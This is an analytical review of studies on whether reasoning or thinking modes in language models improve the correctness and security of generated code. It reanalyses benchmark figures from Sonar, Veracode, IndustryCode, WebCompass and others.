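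A model can spend much of its reasoning on checking without checking thoroughly. For *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) recruited 21 people to judge the reasoning of six models on 100 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical tasks that use many libraries. The most frequent problem was incomplete reasoning (44.5%), most often a failure to consider edge cases (32.17%). Much unsafe code also fails on edge cases, such as an empty list or an index that is one too large.

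### Cutting the traces short

Because a trace often contains a finished function well before it ends, Huang and colleagues tested how much of the trace the answer needs. They collected one new trace per task from each of the four reasoning models, for a total of 3,464, and cut each trace in several places. They added the part before each cut to the original prompt and had Qwen3-32B write the answer with thinking off, so that it could not replace the missing reasoning with a new trace. They repeated this last step three times.

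Three of the cuts kept the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the trace. Two others depended on its content. The repetition rule cut the trace where the text began to repeat earlier phrases. The first-code rule cut it shortly after the first code that could serve as a solution, which for the exercises meant a complete function with a return statement.

After the researchers cut a trace, a second model call wrote a new answer, and for three of the four sources that call used a different model from the original. Any change in accuracy from the original answers could therefore have come from either the missing reasoning or the rewriting. As a control, the researchers also gave Qwen3-32B the full traces and used those answers as the baseline. On the exercises, baseline accuracy was within 0.6 points of the original for every model, so rewriting by itself changed accuracy little.

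The control also gives some of the clearest evidence that the text of the trace matters. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B averaged 71.1% on HumanEval Pro in the main runs. When one of its own full traces was added to the prompt, with thinking off, it reached 76.8%, about the same as with thinking on. Much of this gain may come from copying, because many traces already contain the final function.

The table shows accuracy on HumanEval Pro for each source of traces.

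| Source of the traces | Full trace | First 75% | First 50% | First 25% | Repetition rule | First-code rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76.8% | 76.2% | 74.2% | 72.0% | 76.6% | 73.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.3% | 77.4% | 76.2% | 72.4% | 78.9% | 77.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.7% | 79.1% | 79.1% | 76.4% | 79.3% | 78.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 77.4% | 78.0% | 75.8% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 76.8% |

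Keeping the first half caused no statistically significant loss for any model on any benchmark. Neither content-based rule was clearly better than this half-length cut. The repetition rule preserved accuracy mainly because it removed only 2.2% to 6.4% of the text on the exercises. The first-code rule removed 31% to 46%. On both sets of exercises, it was more accurate than the half-length cut for QwQ-32B and the 70-billion-parameter model, and less accurate for the other two models.

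The second half of a trace may still be useful, even though removing it caused no significant loss. After correction for 180 McNemar tests, even the strongest result needed a p-value below about 0.0003, so only a large loss could count as significant. Keeping only the first quarter of the trace did not produce a significant loss either, although it lowered accuracy on HumanEval Pro for all four models, by 2.3 to 6.9 points. For Qwen3-32B, keeping the first quarter left accuracy within a point of the thinking-off average, and keeping the first half preserved only about half of the gain from thinking. On MBPP Pro, keeping the first half lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 points, but thinking had added little there.

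The method also saves no thinking tokens, because the model writes the whole trace before it is cut. Qwen3's thinking budget cuts the trace while the model is still writing. When the trace reaches the cap, the software inserts an instruction to answer now, and the model answers from the reasoning it has so far. The developers did not specifically train the model to do this. The budget caps every trace at the same number of tokens, whereas Huang and colleagues kept the same fraction of each trace, so longer traces kept more text.

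How much reasoning a model can skip may depend on the difficulty of the task. Xue and colleagues had models redo only the tasks they had already solved, using fewer reasoning steps. Removing 10% to 30% of the steps often did no harm on standard tasks but significantly lowered success on hard ones. Only 14 of the 100 tasks were hard. Some of the drop could also be due to chance, because a model that has solved a borderline task once may fail it on a second attempt even with no steps removed.

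### Limits of the experiment

Qwen3-32B dates from 2025 and is the only hybrid model in the study. Any reasoning in its thinking-off answers would make the measured gain from thinking too small. Both modes used the same 4-bit weights, so compression alone cannot explain the difference in their results. Compression could still have affected the modes unequally, for instance if small errors build up over thousands of tokens of reasoning, and the researchers did not repeat the test at higher precision.

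The results also don't show how thinking affects safety. Without security tests, secure-pass@1 and the secure share of working code cannot be calculated, and the nine or so additional HumanEval Pro solutions could be safer or less safe than the rest. Even with security tests, these tasks would reveal little about memory safety in C and C++, because Python manages memory automatically.

### Harder tasks

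Thinking helps the same model far more on programming contest problems. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, the Qwen3 developers report that Qwen3-32B scores 31.3% with thinking off and 65.7% with it on. Its rating on problems from the contest site Codeforces rises from 1353 to 1977, or from the 71st percentile to nearly the 98th. Every size of Qwen3 scores higher on LiveCodeBench with thinking on, from the smallest model (3.6% to 12.3%) to the largest (35.3% to 70.7%).

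Part of the LiveCodeBench gap may come from the prompts. With thinking off, the developers told the model to return only the program, which also kept it from reasoning in the answer. They removed that instruction with thinking on. Still, the 34-point gain is more than six times the gain on HumanEval Pro, and the type of problem is a likely reason. A contest problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, and the difficulty is finding a method. Qwen3-32B could already solve most of the HumanEval Pro exercises with thinking off. The BugsInPy tasks were much harder for it, but there it may often have lacked code from elsewhere in the project, which it could not work out by reasoning.

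In larger repair tasks, the model can search the project itself. *SHERLOC* (2026), which describes a system that locates bugs, reports that the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-30B found 74.0% of the locations in one benchmark and the "Instruct" version found 10.2%. But the two versions were trained separately, and the Instruct version produced no valid output in 87% of cases. The gap may therefore largely reflect which version had learned to handle a long series of tool calls, rather than a benefit from thinking.

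Tests of the same weights with thinking on and off show much smaller differences on similar tasks. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) used the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects. People had estimated that each task would take a programmer more than an hour. Liu and Han ran the models inside harnesses, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, and turned thinking off without changing anything else. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B attempted each task twice per setting, and HY4-Preview attempted each once per setting. Some totals are lower than planned because a few attempts could not be scored.

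| Model and harness | Solved, thinking on | Solved, thinking off | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, mini-SWE-agent | 28 of 90 | 18 of 90 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Claude Code | 21 of 90 | 22 of 87 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, OpenCode | 15 of 88 | 16 of 86 | 0.77 |
| HY4-Preview, Claude Code | 23 of 45 | 18 of 45 | 0.27 |

For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the benefit appeared in only one of three harnesses and would not be significant after correcting for the three tests. In a single run of HY4-Preview, the model solved nine tasks only with thinking on and four only with it off. Turning thinking off therefore lowered its score by 11 points, but the difference was not statistically significant (McNemar test, p = 0.27).

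Feedback from running code may partly replace thinking. With thinking off, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B took more steps in Claude Code (a median of 126, compared with 103.5 with thinking on) and in OpenCode (78.5, compared with 56), and its accuracy held up in both. In mini-SWE-agent it took slightly fewer steps and did worse. Liu and Han did not test whether the extra steps preserved its accuracy.

Liu and Han also ran Claude Opus 5 on the same tasks in a year-old release of Claude Code that leaves thinking off by default. It solved 34 of 45 tasks, while a current release with thinking on solved 35 or 36 in three runs at more than twice the cost per attempt. The two releases also differ in other ways. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison of two harnesses on only 45 tasks would miss a difference of 12 points about half the time. A comparison of thinking settings on so few tasks could as easily miss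 a gain as large as the one on HumanEval Pro.

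## Industrial and web coding tests where thinking changed the kind of error

Thinking can change which mistakes a model makes even when the number of working programs barely changes. Two benchmarks from April 2026 classify failures by type. In an industrial coding test, a model with thinking on made almost no reasoning errors, but it more often misread the task or put ordinary text in its code. In a web development test, the thinking version of a model built pages that ran more reliably but followed the specification less closely. Neither benchmark tests security, but a model can overlook a security requirement, such as checking the length of an input, as easily as any other requirement.

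### Doubao-1.6 on industrial code

*IndustryCode* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides 125 programming projects from production code in fields such as finance, automation and aerospace into 579 sub-problems. The languages are Python, C++, MATLAB and the statistics language Stata. Each sub-problem's prompt describes the whole project and includes the code from earlier steps. Most tests run the new code and compare its numerical output with the correct values.

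The most detailed results on thinking are for ByteDance's Doubao-1.6. In the table, the "reported" columns give the published figures, and the "rescaled" columns give each figure divided by the total of its reported column.

| Type of failure | Reported, thinking off | Reported, thinking on | Rescaled, thinking off | Rescaled, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning failure | 11.8% | 0.8% | 27% | 1% |
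| Context confusion | 1.9% | 29.2% | 4% | 35% |
| Problem misinterpretation | 15.0% | 30.4% | 35% | 36% |
| Syntax error | 4.4% | 9.4% | 10% | 11% |
| Hallucination | 8.7% | 12.4% | 20% | 15% |
| Truncation | 1.2% | 1.9% | 3% | 2% |
| Total | 43.0% | 84.1% | | |

Zeng and colleagues don't explain what these are percentages of. They don't add up to 100%, as shares of all failures should, or to the share of sub-problems that failed (about 68% with thinking off and 73% with it on), as shares of all sub-problems should. The denominator matters because misinterpretation and syntax errors appear to double in the published figures but hardly change as a share of the listed failures, shown in the rescaled columns. Only the fall in reasoning failures and the rise in context confusion are large in both sets of figures.

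Whether thinking raised or lowered Doubao-1.6's accuracy on sub-problems depends on how the results are averaged. Its reported score, which counts the four languages equally, rose from 24.4% to 27.7% with thinking on. But the published percentages imply that the test set has only 6 Stata sub-problems, against about 191 in Python, 162 in C++ and 140 in MATLAB. Doubao-1.6 solved two of the six with thinking on and none with it off, and without those two its reported score would have fallen. Its accuracy rose in Python (38.4% to 44.5%) and C++ (12.9% to 17.3%) but fell in MATLAB (46.4% to 15.7%). If every sub-problem counts equally, accuracy fell from about 32% to 27%. On complete projects, the reported score, which also counts the languages equally, fell from 7.5% to 5.4%. The percentages imply that the model solved 13 of the 106 projects with thinking off and 12 with it on.

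The same correction changes the picture for other models.

| Model | Reported score, thinking off | Reported score, thinking on | Every sub-problem equal, thinking off | Every sub-problem equal, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.6 | 24.4% | 27.7% | 32% | 27% |
| Doubao-1.8 | 49.3% | 50.1% | 53% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7 | 40.8% | 47.0% | 43% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.1% | 53.6% | 49% | 49% |
| Kimi K2 | 46.8% | 37.6% | 51% | 40% |
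| Qwen3-Max | 55.9% | 49.3% | 58% | 48% |

Zeng and colleagues report an average gain of 4.7 points on sub-problems, but that average includes only the models that improved. When every sub-problem counts equally, two of the six models improved, one stayed the same and three got worse.

The paper defines context confusion, the category that grew most, in one place as a failure to keep the reasoning trace separate from the final code and in another as poor adherence to the prompt. The printed example is a C++ program in which Doubao-1.6 wrote a line of background text about a vegetation index without marking it as a comment, so the program did not compile. Under the first definition, context confusion could hardly occur with thinking off, because the model has no trace to mix into its code. Software that failed to remove the trace before running the code would produce the same errors.

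The labels may also be unreliable, since Zeng and colleagues don't say who assigned them or how. Their example of a misunderstood problem involves a bitmap image header, where the height must allow negative values. They fault Doubao-1.6 for choosing an unsigned type, but the printed code declares the height as `int32_t`, a signed type that can hold negative values.

It is also unclear whether the standard and thinking models had the same weights. Zeng and colleagues describe activating a thinking mode but list the two models as variants. According to ByteDance Seed's *Introduction to Techniques Used in Seed1.6* (2025), the series behind Doubao-1.6 supports adaptive thinking, so the standard variant may also have reasoned on some tasks.

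### Qwen3-VL on web development

*WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) compared two sizes of Qwen3-VL, a family of Alibaba models that accept images and video as well as text. The *Qwen3* models discussed earlier have a thinking switch, but Qwen3-VL comes in separately trained "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions, which *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) evaluates as different models. The thinking and non-thinking results therefore come from models with different weights.

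The benchmark has 1,526 tasks. In some, the model builds a website from a description, screenshots or a video. In others, it edits an existing site or repairs defects the researchers added. A coding agent scores new sites by opening each one in a browser and working through a fixed checklist. Claude Opus 4.5 scores edits and repairs by examining the code changes and screenshots from before and after. Scores run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages of tasks solved.

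| Task and score | 235B Instruct | 235B Thinking | 30B Instruct | 30B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New site: runs without errors | 61.26 | 63.86 | 41.79 | 47.37 |
| New site: follows the specification | 42.14 | 35.02 | 20.80 | 20.87 |
| New site: design quality | 47.06 | 45.21 | 29.28 | 37.47 |
| Editing: targets the instruction | 27.74 | 22.15 | 20.57 | 19.82 |
| Editing: features work | 25.48 | 21.67 | 20.97 | 21.21 |
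| Editing: style is right | 23.53 | 19.06 | 17.93 | 18.20 |
| Repair: targets the cause | 27.30 | 27.02 | 19.32 | 18.08 |
| Repair: interactions work | 68.87 | 68.74 | 50.71 | 51.85 |
| Repair: matches the correct page | 46.88 | 46.28 | 31.35 | 31.31 |

When building new sites, both Thinking versions produced pages that ran more reliably than those from their Instruct counterparts. The larger one scored seven points lower on following the specification, while the smaller one did not drop on that measure and scored eight points higher on design. On editing, the larger Thinking version scored 15% to 20% lower than its Instruct counterpart on all three measures, though Lei and colleagues describe the editing differences as relatively minor. Repair scores barely differed.

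Lei and colleagues did not repeat the comparison, so its margin of error is unknown. The 235B Instruct model scored 42.14 on following the specification in the main results, and 38.59 and 39.97 in two other parts of the study. These scores differ by at most 3.55 points, which is less than the seven-point gap in the comparison.

### The distance explanation

Lei and colleagues found many more errors in which the larger Thinking version left out a requested feature entirely. They attribute this to what they call attention dilution. A web prompt lists many requirements at once, and a long trace puts thousands of tokens between that list and the start of the code, so the model overlooks some requirements. On this account, the 30B model escaped the problem because its traces were shorter.

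Lei and colleagues report no trace lengths, so readers cannot check that last step. The 30B model's score may also have been stable because, at about 21 points, the model was already missing most of the specification and the score had less room to fall.

The editing tasks fit the explanation only loosely. Their prompt puts the instructions before the original site's source code, which is 32,000 to 64,000 characters long, so the instructions are far from the answer even for the Instruct version, which produces no trace. Yet the larger Thinking version lost about as much, in relative terms, on targeting the editing instructions as on following the specification for new sites.

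### Evidence from other instruction-following tests

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of distance directly. The study added writing rules, such as using no commas, to 420 mathematics problems. When the rules were repeated at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning trace, the share of answers that followed every rule rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Distance was not the only thing that changed, because the model also saw the rules twice, and the repetition came after the inserted word "Wait", which prompted the model to keep reasoning. Stating the rules twice at the start of the prompt would have shown how much repetition achieves without nearness.

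The same researchers lengthened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning traces by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The model followed fewer rules the more often they did this. This supports the distance explanation, although forced extensions may also make the reasoning itself worse.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Thinking Fails* that models gave less attention weight to the tokens stating the user's constraints when they reasoned before answering. Some decline is almost automatic, because attention weights add up to a fixed total and a reasoning trace adds many tokens that share it. A model that restates a constraint in its trace can also attend to the copy. Lower attention to the original wording is therefore weak evidence that the model is no longer using the instruction.

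The best-controlled results suggest that distance is not the whole explanation. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested five sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check. With thinking on, the share of prompts where the model followed every rule fell by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but between 10% and 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Compliance improved by an average of 5.3 points on rules that require planning or counting across the whole answer, such as reaching a given number of words, but fell by 8.5 points on rules about exact form, such as avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. Four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family showed the same split.

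If distance were the main cause, compliance should have fallen for both kinds of rule. Trace length also correlated only weakly with success, at −0.10 for the planning rules and +0.18 for the exact-form rules. In the 39 cases where thinking turned a success on a planning rule into a failure, the traces contained text more relevant to the rule, on average, than the traces of answers that passed, so the models had not simply forgotten the rules.

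Much of the loss on exact form was associated with changes in the length of the final answer. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers of similar length, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. IFEval contains no programming tasks, but code also has exact-form requirements. For example, a missing comment mark can stop a program from compiling.

### Other explanations for the web results

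The Thinking version's extra training could have changed how it writes web pages, regardless of how long its traces are. Separately trained pairs of text models also show large gains on some coding tasks and large losses on others. *InCoder-32B-Thinking* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B and for the paper's own model, InCoder-32B, with and without thinking training. Mercury tests how efficient code is, and Spider tests how well a model turns questions into database queries.

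| Benchmark | Qwen3-235B Instruct | Qwen3-235B Thinking | InCoder-32B | InCoder-32B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 53.9% | 80.2% | 53.3% | 81.3% |
| Mercury, pass@1 | 96.9% | 70.3% | 85.6% | 73.4% |
| Spider | 81.1% | 42.6% | 79.7% | 66.7% |

A model that solves 80% of recent contest problems can probably still write database queries. Its answers may have been in a format the test did not accept, or its training may have favored one kind of task over another. These results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

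Output format could also matter in WebCompass. To edit a site, the model has to copy the original text exactly, including spaces, and then supply a replacement. The software discards any change whose copied text does not match the file, so one wrong character could make an edit fail even if the model had followed the instruction. Security tests of Claude have the same problem. Senthil Kumar found that thinking hurt performance on some tasks that require an exact form, including copying a prompt word for word.

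This format problem is less likely on new sites, where the model writes whole files. The Thinking version may have written shorter, simpler pages there. Such pages have fewer parts that can crash and fewer of the requested features, which would explain the better running score and the worse specification score. A limit on total output could contribute to this by leaving less room for code after a long trace. Lei and colleagues don't report the output limit or the length of the pages for this comparison.

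### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive test would give one hybrid model the same web tasks under five conditions:

- Thinking off.
- Thinking off, with neutral text as long as a typical trace between the specification and the answer.
- Thinking on.
- Thinking on, with the specification repeated after the trace.
- Thinking on, with the specification stated twice at the start.

If distance causes the missing features, the neutral text should do about as much harm as thinking. Repeating the specification after the trace should then undo most of the damage, and stating it twice at the start should help much less. If the hybrid model follows the specification equally well with thinking on and off, training is the more likely cause of the gap between the Qwen3-VL versions. The researchers would also need to record the length of every trace and page, and count the responses that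 hit the output limit. Graders should classify the errors without knowing which condition produced them.

Suitable models already exist. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, the hybrid Qwen3 models range from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Lei and colleagues ran one of them, Qwen3-32B, on their text-only tasks, but it scored only 6.5 on following the specification for new sites. That score is too low to show a loss like the one in the larger Qwen3-VL model, so the experiment would need the 235-billion-parameter version or simpler websites.

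## GPT-5 at four effort levels, and other tests of more or less thinking

An on/off switch allows only one comparison per model, but with a graded effort setting, an evaluator can give a model the same tasks at several levels and see where extra thinking stops helping. Sonar, which makes the static analysis tool SonarQube, did this with GPT-5 in 2025. Most of the gain in correctness came between minimal and low effort. At high effort, GPT-5's code contained fewer vulnerabilities per line than at minimal effort, but slightly more per working program.

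### Sonar's test of GPT-5 on Java tasks

GPT-5 wrote solutions to more than 4,400 Java tasks at each of four reasoning effort levels, and Sonar's SonarQube tool scanned all the code. Minimal effort does not turn thinking off, so the test compares less thinking with more. Sonar and Veracode, another company that tests models, both sell code-checking tools. Both rely on static analysis, which can flag harmless code and miss real flaws.

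The results in the table come from Sarkar's *How Reasoning Impacts LLM Coding Models*, except for the issues per 1,000 lines, which are calculated from the rows above them.

| | Minimal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional pass rate | 75.37% | 80.50% | 81.96% | 81.78% |
| Cost of the run | $22 | $47 | $64 | $189 |
| Lines of code | 490,010 | 561,325 | 611,112 | 727,154 |
| Issues found by SonarQube | 13,057 | 13,887 | 16,629 | 19,968 |
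| Issues per 1,000 lines | 26.6 | 24.7 | 27.2 | 27.5 |
| Issues per passing task | 3.90 | 3.88 | 4.57 | 5.50 |

The pass rates come from only 543 of the tasks, Java versions of HumanEval and MBPP. GPT-5 solved about 28 more of them at low effort than at minimal, and about 8 more at medium than at low. At high effort it solved about one fewer than at medium and cost almost three times as much. Sonar published one score per level, so the variation between runs is unknown.

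The issue counts cover the full set of tasks. To get issues per passing task, Sonar apparently applied the pass rate from the 543 tasks to the full set. At high effort, 19,968 issues divided by 5.50 issues per passing task gives about 3,630 passing tasks, which is 81.78% of roughly 4,440. The number of passing tasks is therefore an estimate, and the issue counts include issues in programs that would have failed.

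Most of these issues are unrelated to safety. SonarQube sorts them into vulnerabilities, bugs and "code smells", weaknesses such as duplicated code or poor names that make a program harder to maintain. Code smells make up about 95% of the issues at minimal effort and 96% at high effort. The rise from 3.90 to 5.50 issues per passing task therefore shows that the code became harder to maintain, but almost nothing about whether it became less secure.

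### Flaws per run, per line and per working program

Sonar published the vulnerabilities and bugs at each level only as percentages by type. Security Boulevard's *How reasoning impacts LLM coding models* (2025), a reprint of Sarkar's post, gives the full lists, which are enough to work out the totals. At high effort, for example, 43.84% of the vulnerabilities are of one type (32/73) and 6.85% are of another (5/73), and the other percentages also fit a total of 73. The same method gives 60 vulnerabilities at minimal effort, which agrees with the 0.12 per 1,000 lines reported for GPT-5 at that level in an earlier post by Sarkar (2025).

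The next table uses these totals. Its number of working programs is each pass rate multiplied by the 4,442 tasks that Sonar lists for its benchmark.

| | Minimal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 60 | 49 | 59 | 73 |
| Vulnerabilities per million lines | 122 | 87 | 97 | 100 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 working programs | 17.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 20.1 |
| Bugs | 610 | 543 | 562 | 684 |
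| Bugs per million lines | 1,245 | 967 | 920 | 941 |
| Bugs per 1,000 working programs | 182 | 152 | 154 | 188 |

From minimal to high effort, the number of vulnerabilities rose by 22%. The number of lines rose by 48%, so vulnerabilities per line fell by 18%. The number of working programs rose by only about 9%, so vulnerabilities per working program rose by 12%.

The rate per line favors long programs. If a model adds a thousand harmless lines to a program with one vulnerability, the rate falls but an attacker can still use the vulnerability. GPT-5 did the same tasks at all four levels, so the extra lines at high effort were not extra features the user had requested. For a developer who needs a certain number of working functions, the rate per working program is more useful. The share of working programs that are secure would be better still, but Sonar does not report flaws for each program.

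The differences in vulnerabilities are also small enough to be chance. If flaws occur independently, a total of 60 would typically vary by about 8 from run to run, so 60 and 73 are compatible with no change, as are the two rates per line. The bug totals are ten times larger, and the fall from 1,245 to 941 bugs per million lines is too big to explain by chance. More effort probably made GPT-5's code less buggy per line, but at high effort it wrote so much more code that the advantage per program disappeared.

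### Which flaws became rarer

The mix of vulnerabilities changed more clearly than the total. The table converts the percentages for the six types that occurred into counts.

| Type of vulnerability | Minimal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal and injection | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Misconfigured cryptography | 14 | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| Poor handling of input and output errors | 18 | 25 | 21 | 32 |
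| Missing certificate checks | 5 | 4 | 13 | 11 |
| Passwords or keys written in the code | 3 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Unsafe reading of XML files | 6 | 3 | 7 | 12 |

Path traversal lets a user reach files outside the intended folder, and injection lets a user's text run as a command or query. GPT-5 wrote 12 of these flaws at minimal effort and one across the three higher levels combined. This is the study's best evidence that thinking can make code safer. The flaws had already disappeared at low effort, so a little thinking was enough.

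Sarkar concludes that more reasoning replaces common vulnerabilities with subtler ones, and describes the share of poor error handling as skyrocketing. That share rose from 30% to 44% of all vulnerabilities, but the number per million lines rose only from 37 to 44. Part of the increase in share occurs because when one type of vulnerability disappears, the others make up more of the total even if their numbers stay the same. Hard-coded credentials and missing certificate checks did become more frequent at medium and high effort, but the counts are too small to say by how much.

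SonarQube also ranks flaws by severity, with "blocker" as the worst level. The percentages work out to 21 blocker vulnerabilities at minimal effort, 6 at low, 17 at medium and 22 at high. On this measure, low effort did best and high effort was no better than minimal, which fits poorly with Sonar's summary that medium and high effort produce more secure code. Blocker bugs fell from 47 at minimal effort to 28 at low, 27 at medium and 20 at high.

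Control-flow bugs, such as a condition that can never be true, fell from 148 at minimal effort to 86 at high effort. Concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, rose from 122 to 262. Longer programs do not fully explain this increase, because concurrency bugs also became about 45% more frequent per line. Sarkar attributes the increase to more ambitious, multi-threaded solutions.

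### Sonar's tests of later models

Sonar has since tested many newer models, but it has mostly compared them with each other rather than testing each at several effort levels. In *New data on code quality*, Sarkar reports 198 blocker vulnerabilities per million lines for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 44 for Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking on, and suggests that thinking helped Opus check its code. But Sonnet and Opus are different models, and the comparison did not include Opus 4.5 with thinking off.

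Two models at the same effort level can differ just as much. At high effort, GPT-5.1's code had 53 blocker vulnerabilities per million lines and GPT-5.2's had 16. But concurrency issues rose from 241 per million lines in GPT-5.1's code to 470 in GPT-5.2's. High effort is not a fixed amount of thinking across versions, and the versions also differ in training.

Newer models have not steadily become safer on this benchmark either. In Sonar's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra*, GPT-5.6 Sol passed more tasks than GPT-5.5 (82.0% against 78.7%), but its code had almost three times as many vulnerabilities per million lines (197 against 68). Sonar's earlier post, *OpenAI GPT-5.5*, reported 75 for GPT-5.5, so a difference of about 10% between two effort levels would be no larger than the difference between two published figures for the same model.

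### Claude Opus 4.7 at High and xHigh effort

The more recent *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) compares effort levels in coding agents, which can run their own code before handing it over. Agents built the same web application, a shared board where a team can post, move and discuss cards, 90 times from one detailed specification. Claude Opus 4.7 did 18 of the main runs at High effort and 18 at the next level, xHigh. At each level, six runs had the basic setup, six had a tool for operating the application in a browser, and six had a long prompt asking for a polished design.

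A human evaluator checked 14 requirements in every run. Each requirement earned 3 points if it worked the first time, 2 if it worked after one corrective prompt, and 1 if the fault remained, so the highest possible total was 42. The corrective prompt described the fault without explaining how to fix it.

| | High | xHigh |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score out of 42 | 41.0 | 41.8 |
| Requirements met the first time | 93.3% | 98.8% |
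| Corrective prompts, all 18 runs | 16 | 3 |
| Runs perfect on the first attempt | 5 of 18 (28%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |

From High to xHigh effort, the mean score rose by 2%, while the share of perfect runs more than tripled. The mean rose so little because it was already close to the maximum at High effort. The scoring rule deducts few points for faults that are fixed after one prompt, so a run in which every requirement failed at first and then worked after one prompt would still score 28 out of 42. The 18 runs at High effort lost 18 points in total, 16 for faults fixed after one prompt and 2 for a fault that was never fixed, and the xHigh runs lost 3.

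The share of perfect runs, by contrast, exaggerates the improvement, because a run that fails even one of the 14 requirements doesn't count as perfect. If each requirement fails independently, a 93.3% success rate per requirement gives a 38% chance that all 14 work (0.933 to the power of 14), while a 98.8% rate gives about 84%. An improvement of less than six points per requirement becomes more than 40 points per run. The observed change was even larger, partly because the faults at High effort were spread over many runs.

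For a developer who leaves an agent to work unattended, the share of perfect runs matters most, because the whole application has to work. A developer who is present to report faults may care more about the number of corrective prompts, which fell from almost one per run to one in every six runs. The extra effort raised the median cost comparatively little, by 9% in the basic setup, 21% with the design prompt and 29% with the browser tool.

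xHigh did no better than High in 12 additional runs, for which Mehta replaced the long design prompt with a one-paragraph version. Only one run in six was perfect at each level. With these runs included, the totals are 6 of 24 perfect at High and 17 of 24 at xHigh, which is still a large difference. Mehta did the additional runs several weeks after the others, so something besides the prompt may have changed.

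It is less clear that more thinking caused the gain, because Claude's effort setting changes more than the reasoning trace. In the basic setup, Opus 4.7 produced about as many output tokens at xHigh (a median of 45,000) as at High (46,000), yet perfect runs rose from two of six to six of six. Mehta does not say whether these counts include the reasoning trace. If they do, the model did not write more reasoning in those runs, and the improvement must have come from how it used its tokens.

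The study also used only one application and one evaluator, and it did not assign runs to conditions at random. Most faults at High effort concerned installing packages or starting the application in Docker, which bundles a program with what it needs to run. An agent can find such faults by trying the installation. A missing security check usually produces no error message, so the gain may not carry over to security, which the evaluator did not test.

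### Reasoning models in Veracode's tests

Veracode does test security, but it compares groups of models. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw. The flaws are SQL injection; weak cryptography; cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs code supplied by an attacker; and log injection, in which a user's text creates false entries in a program's log. In each task, the model completes a function that it could write securely or insecurely. The prompt does not mention security, and Veracode scans the result with its own static analysis tool.

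In Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026), reasoning models passed the security check on 56% of tasks and other models on 51%, a difference equal to four of the 80 tasks. Both rates are far lower than Sonar's results might suggest. Even if each vulnerability Sonar found in GPT-5's code had been in a different program, fewer than 2% of the programs would have had one. Veracode chose tasks in which a particular flaw is likely, whereas many of Sonar's are ordinary exercises with little opportunity for one.

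Veracode reports how often the code is syntactically valid, but not whether it does what the task asks, so a function that leaves out the risky part of a task could pass the security check. The security pass rate is therefore not the same as secure-pass@1 or the share of working code that is secure.

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) suggests that internal reasoning may help models catch insecure code before they output it. But the reasoning and non-reasoning groups contain different models, and a few strong ones would be enough to produce the gap between them. In an earlier round of tests, Veracode (2025) found that GPT-5 Mini passed 72% of tasks and GPT-5 passed 70%, while most other models scored between 49% and 59%. If two of ten reasoning models scored 71% and the other eight scored 52%, the group would average 56%, even though those eight did hardly better than the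 models that don't reason.

It is also unclear which models the July comparison covers. The same release gives an average of 56% for all models, but 53%, 51% and 51% for large, medium and small ones. An overall average cannot be higher than every group's average, so these figures must come from different sets of models. The comparison of reasoning models with others may include many older models that the 56% average leaves out.

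Comparing OpenAI's models with each other is more informative. In October 2025, GPT-5-chat, which does not reason, scored 52%, 18 points below GPT-5. Veracode attributes the gap to reasoning but adds that OpenAI may also have trained its reasoning models on security problems. In spring 2026, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored no better than GPT-4.1, an older model without thinking. Veracode presents this as a lack of progress. GPT-5.5 reached 68% in July.

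Default settings could also explain this fall and recovery. GPT-5.1, unlike GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, does not reason by default. If Veracode kept the defaults, it may have tested GPT-5.1 with thinking off. The scores would then be consistent with thinking adding perhaps 15 points on these tasks. This remains a guess, because Veracode does not state the effort levels it used and the weights differ between versions. Running GPT-5.1 on the same 80 tasks with no reasoning and again at medium effort would test it directly.

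### Veracode's October 2026 update

Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since its tests began, with an average score of 62% and a record of 73%, shared by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol. The announcement gives the previous high as 68%, GPT-5.5's score in July, but GPT-5 Mini had already reached 72% a year earlier. The best score has therefore risen by one point, or less than one task in 80.

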